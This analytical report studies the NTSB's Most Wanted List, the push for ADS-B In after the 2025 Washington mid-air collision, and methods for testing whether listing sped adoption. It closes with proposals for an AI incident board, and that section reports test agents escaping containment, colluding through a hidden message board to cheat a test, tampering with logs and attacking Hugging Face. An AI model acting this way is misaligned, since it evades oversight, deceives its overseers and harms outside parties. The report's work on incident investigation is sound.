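Congress began considering a mandate for cockpit traffic displays after the list had ended. The displays use a technology called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's position, altitude and speed, while ADS-B In receives these transmissions and can show pilots where other aircraft are. Since 1 January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out, but not ADS-B In, on aircraft flying above 10,000 feet or in the airspace around busy airports.

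#### When the NTSB first asked for it

At a Board meeting in January 2026, chair Jennifer Homendy said that the NTSB had recommended an ADS-B In requirement 17 times since 2006, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. But a written analysis that the NTSB prepared for Congress a month later dated its position on ADS-B In to 2008.

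The later date has better support. At a Senate hearing in March 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell referred to a 2008 letter in which the NTSB said that equipping aircraft with ADS-B In would bring an immediate benefit, according to a transcript from her office. The letter was probably a response to the FAA's October 2007 proposal to require ADS-B Out. The FAA answered in 2010 that it was premature to require ADS-B In as well.

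After two sightseeing aircraft collided at Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, the NTSB made narrower requests in 2021, this time as numbered safety recommendations rather than a comment on a proposed rule. It asked the FAA to identify areas with heavy air tour traffic and to require the tour operators there to carry both parts of the system, with visual and audible alerts. In October 2023 it wrote again to press the case for aircraft that carry paying passengers. The FAA replied in November 2024 that the current requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more "at this time".

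ADS-B In never had its own heading on the list in these years. The NTSB pursued it through comments, investigations and letters.

#### The collision

On 29 January 2025, about two months after the FAA's reply, a collision involving an American Airlines regional jet arriving from Wichita killed 67 people near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. At a press conference in the following days, Board member Todd Inman said that adopting the NTSB's recommendations would save lives.

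The NTSB then showed what the equipment might have done. The jet's existing collision-warning system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact but did not indicate where to look. It would normally then instruct pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed that instruction close to the ground to avoid false alarms. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

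In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told a congressional committee that, based on a simulation investigators ran, a system using ADS-B In would have given alerts 59 and 35 seconds before impact. Each alert would have included the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance. Homendy gave the committee the full analysis from the final report five days before the report's planned publication so that members could prepare for the hearing.

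The simulation tested when the alerts would have sounded. It does not prove that the pilots, who were busy with a late change of runway, would have avoided the collision. But it gave lawmakers and families a simple figure, which most recommendations lack.

Having a receiver was not enough to protect the helicopter. Its pilots carried tablets that could display nearby aircraft and would have given an alert 48 seconds before impact. But they were flying low at night with night-vision goggles and were probably not looking at the tablets, which pilots usually strap to their thighs. The tablets' sound did not reach their helmets either. NTSB (2026) therefore called on the FAA, in new recommendation A-26-31, to require ADS-B In wherever it requires ADS-B Out, with a cockpit display and alerts that the pilots can hear.

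The helicopter was also not transmitting ADS-B Out. Federal rules exempt military aircraft on sensitive missions, and the Pentagon considered this flight's route sensitive, but the crew had selected a transponder mode that should have broadcast the signal. The NTSB found that the missing signal did not contribute to the accident, because the jet could not have received it and controllers were tracking the helicopter by radar. But a receiver is most useful if every aircraft transmits, so a mandate for civil aircraft alone would leave a gap.

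#### The FAA's change of position

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the FAA partly for failing to carry out earlier recommendations, including those on ADS-B In. By then the collision had led the FAA to support an ADS-B In requirement, which the NTSB had sought without success for some 17 years. At the NTSB's investigative hearing in the summer of 2025, about six months after the collision, a senior official in the FAA's air traffic organisation said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In on newly built aircraft and on all aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out.

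The FAA acted faster on measures that needed no new equipment. It closed part of the helicopter route beside the airport, and in January 2026 it published an interim rule restricting the use of two runways when helicopters are nearby. It also barred controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. But it had not required ADS-B In by November 2026, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*.

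Cost is probably not the main obstacle for small aircraft. The Eno Center put the price of an ADS-B In receiver and display at about $1,500 to $3,000. It also cited a study of 2013 to 2017 in which aircraft with ADS-B In had 53 percent fewer accidents and 89 percent fewer fatal ones, relative to how much they flew. Those figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because owners who chose to buy the equipment may already have been more careful pilots. Airliners are harder to equip. AVweb's *Senate Hearing Focuses On ADS-B In Mandate* reported that witnesses at a June 2026 hearing raised certification, installation time and differences between aircraft.

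#### The bills in Congress

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In for commercial and military flights in busy airspace. The Pentagon then withdrew its support because of the bill's demands on military aircraft. In February 2026 the bill fell one vote short in the House, where it was considered under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

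The House later passed its own bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB had compared the bill as introduced with its recommendations, section by section. It approved of a few provisions, including one to limit scheduled flights at the airport in 30-minute periods instead of longer blocks, which airlines had used to bunch their arrivals. On ADS-B In it found that the bill did not carry out the recommendation, for three main reasons:

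- The bill required equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B In transmissions, which would not oblige anyone to have the function working.
- Outside the airspace nearest to busy airports, it applied only to civil aircraft with turbine engines, although smaller aircraft share much of that airspace.
- A committee would negotiate the rule, and the FAA would have to adopt the committee's recommendations.

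The NTSB's staff thought that this part of the bill would seriously harm their efforts. They suggested that Congress instead order the FAA to implement the recommendation and cite its number, as it had done after the Boeing 737 MAX investigations. This would give a non-binding recommendation the force of law without letting anyone rewrite it. It would also prevent the FAA from correcting a poorly designed recommendation, which is one reason for Congress to be cautious.

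The families of the victims kept pressing Congress, together with Homendy and the main airline pilots' union. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reported that the Army's own investigation, published in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". On 17 November Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement between the two chambers at an event the families had organised outside the Capitol. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash* quoted the union's president, Jason Ambrosi, as saying that Congress must require the systems because the FAA had not.

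Under the agreement, aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). This matches the scope of the NTSB's recommendation for civil aircraft. The lawmakers had not settled the rules for military aircraft, over which the House Armed Services Committee also had a say. Cruz hoped to pass the bill before the end of the year. In early December the military provisions were still unfinished, and the Army had postponed resuming helicopter training flights near the airport, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

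### Whether change followed the listing or the accident

The table sets out the dates for the five cases.

| Measure | First requested | On the list | Accident that drew attention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours for train crews | By 1999 | 1999 and 2006 | None identified, though Chatsworth came just before the law | Law of October 2008 |
| Positive train control | 1970 | 1990–2007, and again from 2013 | Chatsworth, September 2008 | Law of October 2008 |
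| Fuel-tank inerting | 1996 | 1997–2007 | TWA Flight 800, July 1996 | FAA rule of July 2008 |
| Child seats on aircraft | 1979 | 1999–2006 | None | FAA refused in 2005, NTSB gave up in 2006 |
| ADS-B In | 2008, or 2021 as a numbered recommendation | No heading of its own | Washington collision, January 2025 | Agreement in principle in November 2026, not yet law in early December |

Being on the list made no visible difference to how long the NTSB waited for action on train control and ADS-B In. The NTSB listed train control for 18 years without getting a mandate, and Congress then acted within weeks of a collision that killed 25 people. The NTSB pressed for ADS-B In for about 17 years without a heading on the list, and the FAA changed its position only after a collision killed 67.

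Incidents that killed no one had much less effect. At the November 2005 meeting, NTSB staff described three near collisions on runways in the previous six months. In one, at Boston, two airliners with 336 people aboard came very close while taking off from crossing runways. The Board had asked in 2000 for warnings to go directly to pilots and was still waiting. Near Washington, an airliner once came within 200 feet of a helicopter, and a working group set up afterwards recommended moving or removing the helicopter route where the 2025 collision took place. The FAA did not do so until after that collision, which killed 67 people.

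An accident does not guarantee adoption, however. In 2016, after a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recording and monitoring on all charter and commuter flights. The journalists who interviewed Babbitt found that at least 19 people had died in later accidents that led the NTSB to repeat its concern. One was the highly publicized 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. The NTSB also included the subject in a heading on its last Most Wanted List. The FAA had still not adopted the measure when the journalists published their findings in 2025.

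Monitoring would have been harder to argue for than ADS-B In because it identifies risky flying over many flights, so nobody can say it would have warned a particular pilot 59 seconds before a crash. An accident seems to help most when the missing measure could plausibly have prevented it and the technology already exists. Inerting did not meet the second condition in 1996, which may be why a rule took so long to follow the TWA explosion.

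The five cases are also a biased sample. People remember accidents that came before a law and forget the others, and all five measures are prominent enough to have left a long public record. The cases therefore suggest that accidents trigger adoption but do not show how often. A fair test would start from every major accident and trace what happened to the resulting recommendations.

The NTSB's earlier work was still useful to Congress after an accident. Cantwell could cite a 2008 NTSB letter at a Senate hearing, and the bills could require ADS-B In because the agency had already worked out what it wanted. This required a clear recommendation, a record of the FAA's refusals and staff who could analyse a bill quickly, but not a ranked list.

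The ADS-B In campaign therefore weakens the case for keeping a list to reach Congress after a disaster, because the families, the pilots' union and the press supplied the attention that a listing was meant to attract. A list could still be useful for dangers that have not yet caused a memorable accident, when the NTSB has no such allies. Its record on those dangers is poor, since child seats spent eight years on the list without a mandate and train control spent 18. Train crews' hours may be the exception, because the House voted to change them soon after the second listing and almost a year before Chatsworth.

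## Whether listed recommendations were adopted more often or sooner

Five well-known cases cannot show whether listing helped recommendations in general. News21 found in September 2010 that the NTSB had placed 298 recommendations on the list since 1990 and had closed 232 of them, 70 percent acceptably. The NTSB's acceptance rate for all its recommendations was 82.2 percent in 2008, about 12 percentage points higher than the rate for listed ones.

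Recipients adopted about 162 of the 232 listed recommendations that had been closed, or 70 percent. At the general rate, they would have adopted 190. Another 66 listed recommendations were still open in 2010. Even if recipients had later adopted all 66, the share would have reached only 77 percent, still below the general rate. The two lists held 53 recommendations at the time, so about 13 of the 66 had probably left the list while they were still open.

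### What the 82 percent measures

The 2008 rate comes from NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information*, a table of acceptance rates from 1988 to 2008. For 2018, GAO reported that the NTSB had closed 82 percent of its recommendations, whatever the outcome. This does not fit GAO's other numbers. If about 1,200 of some 15,000 recommendations were open, the NTSB had closed about 92 percent. GAO took the 82 percent figure from the NTSB's 2018 annual report, and it may be a mislabeled acceptance rate. By 30 September 2023 the NTSB had issued 15,406 recommendations and 1,051 were open, according to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request* (2024), so it had closed about 93 percent.

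The yearly acceptance rates are also less informative than they look, because they appear to be cumulative, with each one covering every recommendation closed up to that year. The NTSB's table doesn't define them, but they stay between 80.5 percent (1988) and 82.5 percent (1999) and never change by more than 0.4 points from one year to the next. A rate based on a single year's closures would vary much more.

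Even an effective list would have barely changed the cumulative acceptance rate. The NTSB had probably closed more than 10,000 recommendations by 2008. If listing had turned 50 refusals (a sixth of everything the NTSB had listed) into acceptances by then, the overall rate would have risen by less than half a percentage point. It did rise from 81.2 percent in 1990 to 82.1 percent in 1993, but it had been rising just as fast since 1988, before the list existed, and it levelled off after 1994.

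The acceptance rate also depends on when the NTSB closes recommendations that recipients have refused. The NTSB reported that in 2025 it closed 43 recommendations to the DOT agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them (84 percent) acceptably. At the end of that year, another 197 recommendations to the same bodies were open with a response that the NTSB rated unacceptable, including 62 to the road safety regulator NHTSA and 60 to the FAA. If the NTSB had closed all 197 as failures, the year's rate would have been 15 percent, with no change in what the recipients did. The NTSB may have kept listed recommendations open longer than others because it was still campaigning for them. In that case, News21's 70 percent leaves out some refusals.

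### How a useful list could look harmful

The NTSB did not choose the listed recommendations at random. Weinstein told News21 that they tended to be complex, and that some required an overhaul of technology or a change in how the public thought. If recipients were already inclined to refuse them, listed recommendations could be adopted less often or later than the rest because of this selection effect, even if listing helped.

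In a hypothetical example, the NTSB has 200 open recommendations, half of them easy and half hard. Listing raises the chance of adoption from 90 to 95 percent for an easy recommendation and from 50 to 60 percent for a hard one. If the NTSB lists 100 recommendations, 80 of them hard, recipients would adopt 67 percent of the listed recommendations and 82 percent of the unlisted ones, even though listing helps both kinds.

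| | Easy | Hard | Total adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 listed | 19 of 20 adopted | 48 of 80 adopted | 67 |
| 100 unlisted | 72 of 80 adopted | 10 of 20 adopted | 82 |

The list raises the number of adoptions among the 100 listed recommendations by nine, from 58 (18 easy and 40 hard) to 67. Listing still seems to do harm in a simple comparison, because the adoption rate is 67 percent for listed recommendations and 82 percent for the others, a gap of 15 percentage points.

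If the NTSB instead lists mostly easy recommendations, the comparison makes the list look more effective than it is. Suppose that listing has no effect, and the NTSB lists 80 easy recommendations and 20 hard ones. If recipients adopt 82 of the 100 listed recommendations and 58 of 100 unlisted ones, the list appears to raise adoption by 24 percentage points.

The way the NTSB chose recommendations seems to have biased the evidence in both directions. Before 2011 the list included hard cases, which would make News21's figure understate any benefit of listing. For the 2019–2020 list, staff gave points for likelihood of success, and the NTSB chose the "Focused 46" for their prospects. A high adoption rate among those 46 would therefore have been weak evidence that listing helped.

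### Recipients and modes of transport

Some of the 12-point gap probably comes from who received the listed recommendations. In 2007, for example, most went to federal agencies, whereas the NTSB's general acceptance rate also covers companies, local governments and trade associations, many of which can act without writing a rule.

Reporting by Featherston and colleagues allows a closer comparison, although it did not examine the list. The reporters found that the NTSB had sent the FAA 1,396 recommendations since 2000. Of these, 187 were still open, and the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them with new ones. If the FAA had adopted all the rest, about 71 or 72 percent of the closed recommendations would have been closed acceptably, almost the same as News21's 70 percent for listed recommendations.

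The match is only suggestive, because the two counts cover different periods, the journalists grouped replaced recommendations with refused ones, and News21 did not explain how it treated replaced ones. Still, much of the apparent failure of listed recommendations may be due to the ordinary difficulty of getting a federal regulator to act.

The mode of transport matters even more. The table uses the NTSB's figures for fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023).

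| Mode | Open on 30 September 2023 | Closed acceptably in the previous 12 months | Closed acceptably per 100 open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 282 | 38 | 13.5 |
| Highway | 413 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Marine | 103 | 32 | 31.1 |
| Railroad | 221 | 30 | 13.6 |
| Pipeline | 31 | 9 | 29.0 |
| Total (with one intermodal) | 1,051 | 115 | 10.9 |

Highways accounted for 39 percent of the open recommendations but only 5 percent of the acceptable closures. A single year can be unusual, and half of the railroad closures were by local governments, perhaps in response to one request with many recipients. Even so, the gap between highways and the other modes is large enough to matter when judging the list. Half of the last list's items concerned roads, so its recommendations would have seemed slower to be adopted than the NTSB's others even if the list had been effective.

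### How fast listed recommendations closed

News21 did not report how long listed recommendations took to close. For later lists, counts of how many closed in the first year can be compared with an estimate of the usual rate. About 1,200 recommendations were open and the NTSB issued nearly 190 new ones a year, so if the number open was steady, roughly 16 percent of the open ones closed each year.

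At that pace, the NTSB would have closed about 40 of the 268 recommendations on the 2019–2020 list within a year. By January 2020, just under a year after the list's launch, it had closed 35. Listed recommendations were therefore closing at about the normal speed. GAO did not report how many of the 35 were closed acceptably.

According to NTSB (2019), the board had closed six of the first eight recommendations as acceptable by mid-July 2019, including one where the recipient did more than the board had asked. It closed another as unacceptable because the FMCSA had not set up a programme to monitor truck companies' efforts against driver fatigue. It replaced the remaining one with a newer recommendation, which was still open.

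Four of the six successes were requests to companies or trade associations, which could act without a new federal rule. The National Limousine Association, for example, was asked to act on seat-belt briefings for passengers, and Colonial Pipeline was asked to improve its leak detection and its repair of dents. Only one of the eight belonged to the Focused 46, and it was the one that the NTSB replaced. Five months is a short time, but the early successes came from outside the group that the NTSB had publicized most.

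The last list started more slowly. About a year after the Board adopted it, the NTSB had closed eight recommendations and 167 were open, according to *NTSB*, an article in Flight Safety Foundation's aviation safety magazine. At 16 percent a year, it would have closed about 27. None of the eight concerned aviation. Of the 19 open recommendations that dealt specifically with aviation, the NTSB considered the recipient's response acceptable so far on ten and unacceptable on seven, and was waiting for a reply on two. The NTSB described this as "incremental progress".

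The large share of road items may explain some of the shortfall. The pandemic could also have affected the number, as could the staff time available to review replies, because a recommendation stays open until the NTSB has judged the response. These first-year counts show no sign that listing made recipients act sooner, but they would not show an effect that took several years.

### The claim of 422 improvements

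The NTSB's own summary is more flattering. In the archive of its lists, the agency wrote that it had "highlighted 422 'Most Wanted' transportation safety improvements" since 1990, and that this had led to the adoption of "numerous" related recommendations.

The number matches the total of all the headings in the archive. Its 29 lists have 422 entries, with 18 in the 1990 list and ten in the final one. The 1996 list includes two subjects twice, pilot background checks and railroad passenger car safety. Counting each of these once brings the total to 420.

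The total therefore counts a subject again each time the NTSB carried it over to another list. The 2008 and 2009 lists are identical, so their 20 headings contribute 40 entries. Positive train control, under its present or earlier name, appears on 22 lists, and runway collisions and related airport hazards appear on 23. Together, these two subjects account for 45 of the 422 entries.

A subject that the NTSB failed to resolve for 20 years thus adds 20 to the count, compared with one for a subject that a regulator settled within a year. The total rises with delay as well as with the breadth of the agency's work. The NTSB claimed only to have highlighted the improvements, but a reader could easily mistake 422 for the number achieved. The archive does not include a count of the recommendations that recipients adopted.

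### What researchers have studied

Roggow (2025) called research on the list scarce in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*. Roggow analysed 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019 and its correspondence with the recipients, using software to classify the tone of the letters as positive, negative or neutral. The tone stayed mostly the same over time and over repeated exchanges, but it differed between recipients and when the NTSB rated the outcome unacceptable.

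Roggow did not set out to compare listed recommendations with others, so his study does not test the list. He did question one of the list's premises. Barry Sweedler, a former head of the NTSB's safety recommendations office, had written that the agency considered an issue for the list partly because recipients could deal with it promptly. Roggow pointed out that several issues had stayed on the list for years.

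Roggow reported that Sweedler's own review, covering 1967 to 1995, found that recipients had accepted and carried out more than 80 percent of nearly 9,000 recommendations. This is again the rate for all recommendations, with no separate figure for those on the list. Roggow also cited a study by Waycaster and colleagues of safety measures adopted between 2002 and 2009. It found far more new regulation in commercial aviation than in other modes of transportation, partly because of investigations into major crashes. A comparison of listed and unlisted recommendations would therefore have to account for both the mode and any recent accident.

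### The first years without a list

The NTSB closed 115 recommendations acceptably in fiscal year 2023, the last full fiscal year with a list, and 113 in calendar year 2025. If listing had led recipients to adopt more recommendations, the number should have fallen after the list ended, but it stayed about the same.

The answer changes if 2025 is compared with the average for the previous four years, three of which had a list. The NTSB reported that acceptable closures averaged 188 a year from 2021 to 2025. Since there were 113 in 2025, the average for 2021 to 2024 must have been about 207, so closures in 2025 were 45 percent lower. The NTSB explained that the number "fluctuates for various reasons".

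Even the 2025 figure is uncertain. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, a web page updated in August 2026, lists 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures for that year, while the annual report lists 113 and 12. According to the page, the NTSB counts each new recommendation once but counts closures by recipient. The annual report may follow a different rule, since it lists 131 new recommendations but 302 "issued", probably because that total includes each recipient separately. The share of closures that were acceptable is similar in both sources, at 88 percent on the page and 90 percent in the report.

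That share is higher than the NTSB's long-run rate of about 82 percent, but it does not show that recipients became more willing to adopt recommendations after the list ended. It excludes the many refusals that the NTSB leaves open. Also, 16 of the 113 acceptable closures were urgent recommendations, which recipients tend to settle quickly after a disaster.

NTSB staff also reviewed fewer responses from recipients, 132 in fiscal year 2025 compared with 287 in 2023. Fewer reviews would mean fewer closures even if recipients were doing as much as before. But recipients may have sent fewer responses because they had less progress to report, which would be closer to an effect of ending the list. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

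The NTSB still publicizes a few recommendations each month in its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, but these have already been adopted. Roggow noted the shift from unresolved problems to recent successes. Recipients may enjoy that attention, but it puts no pressure on those that have refused a recommendation.

The totals count closures of all recommendations, but only a minority of recommendations were on the list. If closures of listed recommendations had halved after 2023 while other closures held steady, the total would have fallen by much less than half. To find an effect of the list, a researcher would have to track the listed recommendations separately.

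### What a better test would need

The NTSB's public database, CAROL, holds most of the necessary records. Roggow obtained each recommendation's issue date, recipient, status and any closing date, as well as the letters. A researcher would have to add the dates when each recommendation was on the list. The NTSB published the recommendations attached to its lists from 2017 on, but a researcher would have to reconstruct those for older lists, as News21 presumably did.

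#### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison matches each listed recommendation with one or more unlisted ones that went to the same kind of recipient, in the same mode of transport, at about the same time. The matched recommendations should also ask for a similar step, because issuing a new federal rule takes longer than sending a letter to an association's members. Matching on the NTSB's rating of the recipient's latest reply also helps, because the rating records whether the recipient was already cooperating.

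Matching on these features would still miss some of what the staff knew, such as whether a regulator had privately agreed to act. The best comparison is therefore with recommendations that nearly made the list, such as those on weather preparedness, which staff left out of the 2019–2020 draft. Comparing these with recommendations on subjects that the NTSB narrowly accepted would reduce the selection effect, although there are few such cases in any one year.

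Recommendations to the states need to be analyzed separately. The 2019–2020 list had 11 that went to all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Counting every recipient turns these into 561 requests, more than twice the 268 recommendations on the whole list, so they would dominate the overall results. But if each recommendation is counted only once, it looks like a failure even after 30 states have acted on it.

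#### Counting the recommendations that are still open

The speed of adoption is harder to measure because many recommendations have not finished. Suppose the NTSB has listed ten, of which five closed after two years and five are still open after eight. The average for the closed ones is two years, which is far too short as an estimate for all ten. A better measure divides the number of closures by the total time that all the recommendations have been open:

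Closing rate = 5 ÷ (5 × 2 + 5 × 8) = 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 a year

The open recommendations count for the eight years in which they did not close, and nobody has to guess when they will. Statisticians call this approach survival analysis, because medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. A standard version, the Cox model, can also allow for the other features of each recommendation:

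Closing rate at age t = basic rate at age t × e^(βL + γX)

Here L is 1 while a recommendation is on the list and 0 otherwise, and X stands for features such as the transport mode and recipient. The researcher estimates β and γ from the data. If e^β were 1.3, recipients would be adopting listed recommendations at a rate 30 percent higher than similar unlisted ones of the same age. A value of 1 would mean that listing made no difference.

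This calculation should count only acceptable closures as adoptions. When the NTSB gives up on a recommendation, the researcher should record that as a separate outcome, not treat the recommendation as one that might still be adopted. Otherwise, a list full of abandoned recommendations could look like one whose recommendations were adopted slowly.

The NTSB issued 14 recommendations on runway incursions to the FAA in May 1986 and put the subject on its first list in 1990, according to NTSB testimony to Congress. Any of the 14 that joined the list had already been open for more than four years, and counting those years as listed time would make adoption after listing look slower than it was. The FAA might also have dealt with the easiest of the 14 by 1990, leaving the harder ones to be listed. A fair comparison would use unlisted recommendations that had also been open for four years.

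#### Before and after

The researcher could then check whether the closing rate changed when a recommendation joined the list. This check also needs the comparison group, because the NTSB often listed a subject after an accident or before a legal deadline, when the recipient was likely to speed up anyway. If listed recommendations were already closing faster than their counterparts in the year or two before listing, that trend cannot be attributed to the list.

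The retirement of the list allows a cleaner comparison, since every recommendation came off it on the same date and the NTSB did not end the programme because of the prospects of any one of them. If the list had been working, the closing rate for those recommendations should have fallen after 2023 relative to the rate for similar unlisted ones. A lack of change would be harder to interpret, because two years of publicity might still influence a recipient after the list ended.

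The numbers are small, though. If 160 listed recommendations were still open at the end of 2023 and 16 percent would normally close each year, about 47 would close within two years. If ending the list cut that rate by a quarter, to 12 percent, about 36 would close. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11, so even a fairly large effect might not be visible by the end of 2025. The researcher could add the redesign of June 2011, after which specific recommendations were no longer listed individually, and the recommendations that the Board removed in other years while they were still open.

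Adoption would also need an independent check, because the NTSB decides whether a response is acceptable and had an interest in its main campaign looking successful. Closing a recommendation also does not prove that the hazard is gone, as GAO pointed out in its 1996 audit of the FAA. Reviewers who did not know which recommendations had been on the list could read a sample of the files and judge how much of each request the recipient had carried out, giving partial credit for steps such as the FMCSA's ban on handheld phones.

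## Proposals for an AI safety board, and who investigates AI incidents now

No organization investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. When an AI system escapes its developer's control, the developer usually investigates, decides what to publish and judges whether the problem is fixed. Researchers have been proposing an independent board for about ten years, and two bills introduced in late 2026 would create something close to one.

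### The National Algorithms Safety Board

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. It would be outside any government agency and, like the NTSB, would investigate accidents without regulating anyone. He suggested that industry could start one voluntarily. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated* described a broader version, in which the board would also review programs and disclose how they work. That is closer to an auditor's job, because it requires regular access to companies' systems, not just after a failure.

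At a 2019 workshop, Shneiderman accepted that the board might not work exactly like the NTSB. GeekWire reported that he suggested a "SWAT team" of specialists who would join other agencies' investigations in fields such as health care, highway safety and financial markets. The team could rely on the legal powers of the agency it was helping, but it would have no investigation to join if an incident fell outside every agency's field. Shneiderman also wanted the equivalent of a flight data recorder for every algorithm.

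Shneiderman restated the idea in an essay in *The Hill*, according to Maryland Today. These versions largely left open who would appoint the members and whether anyone would have to respond to them. A board founded by industry could ask for evidence but could not require anyone to provide it.

### Whether recommendations should bind

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes a stronger proposal. A government agency would have the authority to obtain whatever it needed to find an incident's root cause, and developers would have to make any changes it recommended to their safety and security measures. The paper justifies these powers by comparing them to existing regimes, including aviation, where the NTSB has full access to flight records and the FAA then issues rules that companies must follow. In aviation, however, the two powers belong to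 separate agencies.

Binding recommendations would prevent the decades of delay the NTSB faced over train control. But the agency would sometimes have to investigate the failure of a safeguard it had ordered. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department to avoid such conflicts. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports separation, arguing that without it operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. It draws on work by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the European Union to add two aviation principles to its AI Act: independent investigation authorities, and incident reporting kept separate from liability.

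The EU also currently relies on companies to investigate themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers must investigate after an incident, but that nothing specifically requires providers of AI systems to report their findings.

Investigators also need evidence to be preserved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this material for investigators, and suggests that governments could require them to. Without such a rule, a company might routinely delete its logs before a subpoena arrived.

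### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been using an unsanctioned message board, and some worked together on ways to cheat the test.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July and promised a technical report, with its own Safety and Security Committee overseeing the review. Two days later, a White House official said the President's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, after the security company CrowdStrike helped check them. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies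 to study their models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, published a separate analysis. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from the company, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except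 where they noted it.

The investigators published embarrassing findings, including that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. But OpenAI had let them in, and it evidently had some control over what they could publish. Another developer could decline to admit outside investigators. The NTSB also depends on companies for technical help, but it sets the scope of its investigations and excludes those companies from the analysis.

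In response, OpenAI committed to isolating its test environments, restricting their internet access and controlling access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It also said it would use more computing power to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

The METR and Redwood investigation focused mainly on how the agents had behaved and why. METR's president, Chris Painter, made broader requests to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, urging companies and the federal government to tell the public more about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators supported more public reporting, but the hearing ended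 without agreement on next steps.

No outside body appears to publish a record of whether OpenAI has kept its commitments. The company can announce that it has finished a measure, but nobody else is responsible for judging the work and closing the item. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. A body tracking the August commitments would have had to ask whether they covered that case too.

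At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Liability could make companies more careful, but also less willing to report incidents or speak freely to investigators. Congress could impose liability and still encourage candor by keeping an AI board's reports out of lawsuits, as it did with the NTSB's.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

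The closest American precedent was the short-lived Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran it. Its members were government officials and outside experts, some of whom worked full-time in the private sector, according to The Washington Times (2024). The board therefore had current technical knowledge, but some members might have to review a competitor or a customer.

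The executive order called for the board to first review the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which hackers reached federal agencies through a software supplier. The board instead began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported on it in 2022. It never published a review of SolarWinds. Its second report, in 2023, covered the hacking group Lapsus$, and its third, in April 2024, covered an intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

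Nobody was required to respond to the board's recommendations, and the board did not keep a public record of which were open or closed, as the NTSB does. Its first two reports were addressed largely to whole industries and several agencies at once, so their effect is hard to establish. The response to the Microsoft report was clearer. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House hearing that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the report had raised and was acting on the recommendations that applied to it. Microsoft had strong reasons to respond because it was a major government supplier and the subject of a congressional hearing. The report may have worked mainly by giving lawmakers an authoritative account they could use to question the company.

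The board also had no power to compel evidence. DHS's draft *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would make the board permanent by law. Under the draft, the board could open a review after a major incident or by a two-thirds vote, and its chair would send each report to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The department also wanted board members to have subpoena power. At a January 2024 Senate hearing, Herr (2024) urged patience, noting that the first US body for investigating civil aviation accidents dated from the 1920s and did not take its current form until the 1970s.

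Congress did not pass the bill. In January 2025 the new administration ended the appointments of all members of the board and of the department's other advisory committees. The board was then examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. Four Democratic senators later asked the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

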